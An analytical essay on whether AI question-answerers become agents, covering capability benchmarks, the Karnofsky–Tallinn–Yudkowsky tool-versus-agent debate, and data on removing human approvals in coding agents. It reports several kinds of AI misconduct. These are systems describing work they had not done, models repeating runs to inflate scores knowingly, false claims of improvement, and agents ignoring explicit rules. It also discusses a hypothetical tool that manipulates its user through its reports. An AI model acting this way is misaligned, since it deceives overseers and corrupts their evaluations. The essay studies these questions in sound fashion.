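By then, few tasks remained that the models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would take to do them instead of timing anyone. The horizon estimates also became sensitive to the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered them by up to 20% for recent models. It considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the old tasks.

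METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, then published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

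Models did much worse when the task called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task only requires an answer, so the weakness isn't limited to autonomous action.

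Results from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these tasks, agents succeed half the time at lengths of at most a few hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. He has a good case about the current level of ability, but progress inside OpenAI was still fast, since by October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

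OpenAI's figures also show that length is only part of the difficulty. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, taking it from 46% to 21%, but it fell only to 35%. The kind of work made a larger difference, which a single horizon doesn't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

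### Tests that end with an answer

Leading models now score nearly perfectly on some very hard question-answering tests, but they still have room to improve on tests of long practical work. The GPT-6 Astra scores below come from ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
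|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software development and similar work | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each test's makers decide how hard to make it. Comparing models with the standard expected of a professional is more informative. The research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two at the top of its general index of capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

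Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set nine systems to work on 15 open scientific problems, with internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions. The judge found that 114 failed on scientific integrity, mostly because the system described work it had not done. More time didn't help. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent 19.5 hours on an average problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its assessment of a paper's quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the ranking is less certain than the general result.

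### Memory and learning from results

Running the same model with and without memory shows how much memory contributes. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when the software deleted that reasoning after every move. A tester who saw only the lower score might attribute the failures to a lack of ability in the model rather than to the deleted reasoning.

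The higher score also shows that the model can learn from results within a game. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester.

Learning from one attempt to the next seems to be harder. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to test whether they improve. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they did. New models can still be much better than old ones, even if no model learns from its own attempts. Leading models could barely win the card game Slay the Spire a few months before October, but they now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, according to a staff page, Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*.

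### Keeping to a goal, and knowing when to stop

Agents can also lose track of what someone asked them to do, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The study followed two agents through research projects lasting up to six days. Each agent received the main question of an unpublished paper, $3,000 for model calls, a computer with internet access, and credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

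The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to get their drafts reviewed and how long the paper could be. A researcher could measure this problem by counting how many of the original instructions an agent still follows at the end.

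The two agents also stopped too soon. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets, and that one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward.

The agents' reviews of their own drafts are especially relevant to oracles. Across dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper and keeping the same approach. So the model often gave a good answer when a program prompted it to find the paper's faults, but the agent built on that model didn't use the answer well.

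Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also asks whether the failures were caused by the model or by the scaffold, which handles much of the planning and budgeting. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore probably not specific to OpenClaw, though another scaffold might still do better. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early conclusions.

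Asking for help can make up for many of these weaknesses. Suppose the agent that makes a lasting mistake on 1% of its steps has a person check its work after every ten steps, and it redoes any block that contains a mistake. Each block succeeds 90% of the time, so the agent needs about 11 blocks to complete 100 steps. It does about 11% more work and is less autonomous because it relies on a person for about 11 checks, but its chance of finishing rises from 37% to nearly 100%.

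### Models that already knew the answer

Epoch AI came closest to comparing what models know with what they can do in an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Models had to develop a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

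Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper about this method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method produced none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the result.

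Newer models had apparently memorised the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, without mentioning where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct it but stopped after several discouraging experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of them matched the original result.

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. The comparison is rough because GPT-6 Astra was both stronger and better informed. But Claude Fable 5 had the paper, so it didn't need to come up with the ideas itself, and it still fell short.

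An all-knowing oracle would not necessarily fall short in the same way. A paper leaves out much of what its authors learned, such as which disappointing runs to ignore and which setting to change next. The oracle would know these details, and a simple loop could query it for them one at a time. Much of the apparent gap between knowing and doing therefore comes from not knowing every detail of how to make an idea work.

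Agents do better when they have a clear score to improve. Prime Intellect asked several models without internet access to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. No model found a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest because they chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better.

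### What omniscience would supply

The table applies the six abilities to the all-knowing oracle. "Permission" includes both consent and the technical access that goes with it.

| Ability | Possible measure | Would omniscience supply it? | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Success per step, or time horizon | Yes for choosing each step, no for carrying it out | Equipment that works |
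| Recovery | Share of planted mistakes found and repaired | Yes for finding the mistake and the best repair | A program that checks after each step, and permission to make the repair |
| Lasting memory | Score with and without stored notes | Yes, if it knows what has happened so far | Stored notes, if it knows only what people tell it |
| Learning from results | Improvement over repeated attempts | Mostly, since little would be left to learn | New observations, where existing evidence can't settle the matter |
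| Keeping to a goal | Share of instructions still followed at the end | No, though it would always know what the goal was | A goal, which the program repeats at every step |
| Stopping or asking | How often work declared finished really is finished | Partly, since it would know whether the work met a given standard | A choice of standard, and permission to act without asking |

An all-knowing system would have most of the abilities that today's models lack. Judging whether an experiment has failed, which repair will work and whether a paper is good enough depends on knowledge, and the agents of 2026 do it poorly because they don't know enough or don't use what they know. Most of what omniscience wouldn't provide is easy to build. A few lines of code can repeat a goal, check the result of each step and store notes, as in the reservoir program. The system would also need permission to act,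 which takes no engineering skill but can only come from people.

A system that knows much less than an oracle needs the same additions and must also acquire the abilities it lacks. An engineer who connected the reservoir program to a current model could therefore get an agent that runs all summer but makes bad decisions, such as emptying the reservoir in June.

### Scales of autonomy

Published scales of autonomy mostly grade how people and a system divide the work between them. Morris and colleagues, whose *Levels of AGI* rates performance separately, list six levels:

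- Level 0: no AI.
- Level 1: the AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task.
- Level 2: the AI is a consultant, with a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it.
- Level 3: the AI is a collaborator, and works with people as an equal.
- Level 4: the AI is an expert that leads the work while people guide it.
- Level 5: the AI is a fully autonomous agent.

The all-knowing oracle is at level 2.

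*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, names its five levels after the user's role instead: an operator who directs the system, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant whom the system asks for advice (the other scale uses "consultant" for the machine), an approver who signs off important steps, or an observer who can only watch and switch the system off. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An engineer could move the same model from the lowest level to the highest by removing the points at which it has to wait for a person.

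AI companies' safety frameworks set a different kind of threshold, based on what a model could do if allowed to. Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research, automation and acceleration. In its 2025 framework, a model reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google lists both levels as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%.

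OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra to have crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Business Standard describes that threshold as the ability to find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, largely without help. During tests, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The threshold doesn't require initiative, so a model can cross it and still do nothing until someone gives it a task.

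### Is there a sharp line?

Kapoor and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They consider a system more of an agent if it works in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, or uses the model's output to determine what happens next. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe machine intelligence as a continuum, and suggest that the future may look more like a series of large changes than one sudden step.

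A gradual improvement can look sudden because errors compound. As success per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of finishing a 1,000-step job rises from 0.004% to 37%. Someone who tried only jobs of that length would see constant failure quickly change to frequent success, even though the success rate on ten-step jobs would rise only from 90% to 99%.

Error recovery could produce a real threshold. Suppose each mistake causes m further mistakes, on average, before the agent repairs it. Those mistakes cause others in turn, so one original mistake leads to an expected total of:

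1 + m + m² + m³ + …

If m is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − m), which is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and on a long enough job the agent falls further behind in fixing its mistakes. So when m is just below 1, a slight increase can leave an agent unable to keep a long project in order.

But m depends on the work as well as the agent. The same model may have an m well below 1 on code with good automatic tests and above 1 on research, where a wrong assumption can affect every later experiment. OpenAI's success rates of 79% for one kind of task and 25% for another are consistent with this. Models will therefore probably become autonomous at different times in different kinds of work.

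## Why do developers turn answerers into agents?

An engineer can turn an oracle into an agent with a short program, so an oracle will stay an oracle only if the people who run it choose not to write that program. Long before anyone had built a general question-answering system, researchers were arguing about whether people would make that choice.

### A map service for everything

Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn debated this question in a phone call and six weeks of emails (*Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, 2011). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted the value of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, defended the institute. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call.

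Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. In a 2012 essay, which *LessWrong* readers discussed in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he described a tool and an agent as programs that differ only in their second step:

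```
tool:   1. find the action that scores best on P, using data D
        2. show it to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives

agent:  1. find the action that scores best on P, using data D
        2. carry it out
```

If programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can always build the tool instead of the agent. Karnofsky expected them to, because nearly all existing software worked as a tool and people wouldn't let a computer act in the world until they were very confident it was safe. He also argued that the tool would have no reason to deceive its user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximize P.

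Tallinn replied that turning a tool into an agent would be just as easy, because someone could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked the tool for the best action and carried it out. He also expected rival groups to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky largely accepted both points, but he thought an unscrupulous owner would sooner ask for weapon designs than let the system act on its own. Tallinn put the chance of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%, because it required the first general AI to be a tool, to have no harmful side effects, and never to help anyone create a different kind of AI.

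### Does planning already require an agent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued earlier that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. In 2012 he replied to Karnofsky at length.

The tool Karnofsky sketched checks every possible action. But the reservoir manager has 10²⁰ possible schedules, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. A good planner therefore has to choose which plans to examine. Yudkowsky used the example of a Rubik's Cube, where a program can easily calculate what any sequence of turns will do, but researchers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. Predicting the effects of an action is thus only part of planning, and a planning tool must contain much the same search as an agent.

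However, a search can have a target without affecting anything outside the computer. Route-finding software, for example, concentrates on roads that lead towards the destination and stops when it finds a route. Yudkowsky showed that a tool and an agent would be similar inside, but that doesn't imply that the tool would start to act.

His stronger point was about the tool's second step. A plan may be too complicated for anyone to check, so the tool has to choose what to say about it. Suppose the reservoir tool picks the report that will make the manager's expectations match what happens. It could do very well by persuading her to open the gates and leave them open, because the level of an empty reservoir is easy to predict. A tool that picks its reports this way is already pursuing a goal in the world, because it chooses its words for their effect on her.

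Karnofsky's design avoids this if separate, fixed code displays the plan without predicting the reader's reaction. In a language model, though, the same network produces both the plan and the explanation. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that his view of the risks from advanced AI had changed. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's models, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its results, and that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had potential.

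### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, who helped to define the oracle, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool asked for the best way to achieve a goal with the available resources would often recommend turning itself into an agent. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable one the user has, so Armstrong concluded that the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

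In the reservoir example, a program that consults the oracle every week does better than a fixed schedule. If the manager asks how best to keep the reservoir above half full, a truthful oracle will therefore tell her to connect it to the valves. Armstrong adds that the plan may be less obvious, and that people might simply end up consulting the tool so often, and following its advice so faithfully, that it is in effect an agent.

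An agent is more useful than a tool when circumstances may change during the job, or when the job has more steps than a person wants to carry out. "Almost any goal" is therefore too strong, since someone who asks for a mathematical proof just needs the proof. A commenter objected that a tool told to do one thing and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and that the plan can be to turn the tool into an agent.

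That reply is correct, but Armstrong also says the tool would be "motivated" to make people convert it, and this doesn't follow. An accountant can tell a client that closing the business would save the most money without wanting it to close. Likewise, the oracle can correctly report that connecting it to the valves is the best plan without preferring that plan.

The difference would show if the manager asked for the best schedule she could carry out by hand. An oracle with no preference would give her that schedule, but an oracle that wanted control of the valves might give her a poor one to change her mind. Armstrong's argument doesn't show that an oracle would want control.

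His argument is more convincing as a prediction about what people will do. If connecting the oracle is the best plan, an honest oracle will give that answer when asked, and people who follow its advice will build the agent. The manager can refuse, but the oracle can also tell her how much water she is likely to lose by refusing.

### What it costs to ask a person

People would also have reasons to build agents even if no machine advised them to. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, gives two in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, one of which is economic. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. And as machines get faster, the person who approves their work becomes the slowest part of the process.

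Suppose a task has 1,000 steps. The model takes 6 seconds on each step, and a person takes 30 seconds to read and approve it.

| Arrangement | Model's time | Person's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every step | 1 h 40 min | 8 h 20 min | 10 h |
| The same, with a model ten times as fast | 10 min | 8 h 20 min | 8 h 30 min |
| Person spends 5 minutes reviewing every 100 steps | 1 h 40 min | 50 min | 2 h 30 min |
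| No approvals | 1 h 40 min | none | 1 h 40 min |
| No approvals, with a model ten times as fast | 10 min | none | 10 min |

Gwern relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the model accounts for a share f of the total time, speeding up the model alone cannot make the whole process more than 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Here f is one sixth, so even an infinitely fast model would make the task only 1.2 times as fast. Removing the approvals makes it 6 times as fast with the slower model and 51 times as fast with the faster one, so the incentive to remove them grows as models improve. The table assumes the person is always ready. If they took five minutes to notice each request, the task would take another 83 hours.

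Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy, as tasks that still need people delay everything else. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, people chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, they mainly chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

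Developers of programming agents give a similar reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent kept asking for approval. In auto mode, the system automatically checks whether each action is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive anyway.

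The approvals also protected users less than they seemed to. Users had been granting 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

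The testers were working on practice code and may have been less careful than they would be with their own, and Anthropic benefits if customers let its agents do more. But the pattern was similar in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

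Checking each step of an all-knowing oracle's plan for mistakes would waste time, because it would contain none. The manager might still object to the plan's purpose, but she could do that once, without approving every valve movement.

### Do agents become more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that agents learn more because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a gate starts to leak at one of 1,024 possible water levels. A system that chooses which level to test can halve the range each time and find the answer in 10 tests, while one that receives results for random levels will typically need more than 1,000. Similarly, AlphaGo learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

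Gwern also applies the idea to a system's internal choices, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem and which examples to train on. He offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it can match any tool and sometimes beat it.

Many of these choices don't require an agent in the ordinary sense. A system that decides how long to think about a question still affects the world only through its answer, so an oracle can do this too. Testing the gate is different, because someone or something has to change the water level.

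An all-knowing oracle would gain little even from that. It would already know when the gate leaks, unless the existing evidence didn't settle the question, in which case it could recommend the best test for a person to run. The argument is stronger for developers who are still trying to build such a system. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could overcome a shortage of good training data by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

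The economic argument, by contrast, applies fully to an all-knowing oracle, because somebody still has to act on its answers and people will pay to avoid doing that work themselves.

### How the predictions turned out

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) asked Effective Altruism Forum members which side had been right. JP Addison replied that both had been fairly wrong, since AI had become far more general than supporters of tools would have predicted, yet was "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him because he had expected such general ability to require agency.

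Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that developers were heading for agents by default and that "coordination is needed to not build agents". He said he would have been very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't learn during use or take long series of actions without people, unless coordination was the reason.

The five years end in April 2028, but developers have already built systems that take long series of actions by themselves. A user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. There is less evidence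 that models learn much during use.

Karnofsky was right that a system could be very capable and still only answer questions, as the first popular chatbots did. But he expected people to wait until they were very confident an agent was safe, and companies released agents widely while they were still discovering problems such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. His 2012 claim that nearly all software worked as a tool also overlooked many programs that already acted on their own. Yudkowsky pointed out that cars' stability control and high-speed trading programs act without asking a person first.

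Tallinn and Gwern predicted more accurately how the change would happen. Developers turned chatbots into agents by training them on long tasks, running them in loops and reducing the time the models spent waiting for people. The chatbots' ability to plan didn't make them agents by itself.

Karnofsky's 2012 essay described one way a tool could gradually become an agent. People could give it more freedom to collect data by removing particular human checks once experience showed that it worked as intended. Users have since done something similar. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had partly replaced approving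 each step with watching and stepping in.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he believes a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt.

### When might developers hold back?

The main reason to keep a system as a tool is that a person sees each plan before anyone acts on it. They can compare it with the alternatives and reject it, so a mistake or a hidden goal causes harm only if they miss it. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, is meant to preserve this advantage in very capable systems.

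*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the assumption that highly capable AI would be a single agent with goals, and proposes a collection of AI services instead. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up Drexler's idea as a future in which AI looks like current AI but better, and gives Google Translate as an example. Even a perfect translator would only translate, and his idea is most plausible for work like this that ends with an answer. Agents have spread fastest in software development, which involves many small steps and accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February data.

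Whether human approval is worthwhile depends on how much damage a mistake would do. In the 1,000-step task, the approvals take 8 hours 20 minutes, which costs $500 if the person earns $60 an hour. If one of the steps is dangerous, and the person is as likely to refuse it as the testers in Anthropic's experiment were, that step would have to do more than about $3,700 of damage for the approvals to pay for themselves. The person adds even less if the automatic check is already running. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116, so the damage would have to exceed about $88,000.

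Most mistakes in code do far less harm than opening the wrong dam gate above a town could, because a programmer can undo them. The dam's operators therefore have good reason to keep a person in charge of the gates. Anthropic likewise still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems.

People could also approve only the irreversible steps, which seemed to make up 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's data. Spending five minutes on each would add 40 minutes to a task of 1,000 actions, provided the software reliably recognised them. Reviewing the overall plan may also be a better use of people's attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

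Human approval adds relatively little delay when the work is slow for other reasons. If an oracle proposes a ten-year drug trial, a month of human review adds less than 1% to the total time. In high-speed trading, even a second's delay would ruin the strategy. Developers are therefore likely to keep using answerers instead of agents longest in fields where experiments or construction take years.

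Competition can still eliminate human approvals whose benefits to society outweigh their drawbacks. A company that keeps them is slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, while other people may bear much of the harm from the rivals' mistakes. Gwern expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. A law that required human approval for opening the gates of any large dam would impose similar delays and expenses on every operator, so none would lose business to a less careful rival by complying.
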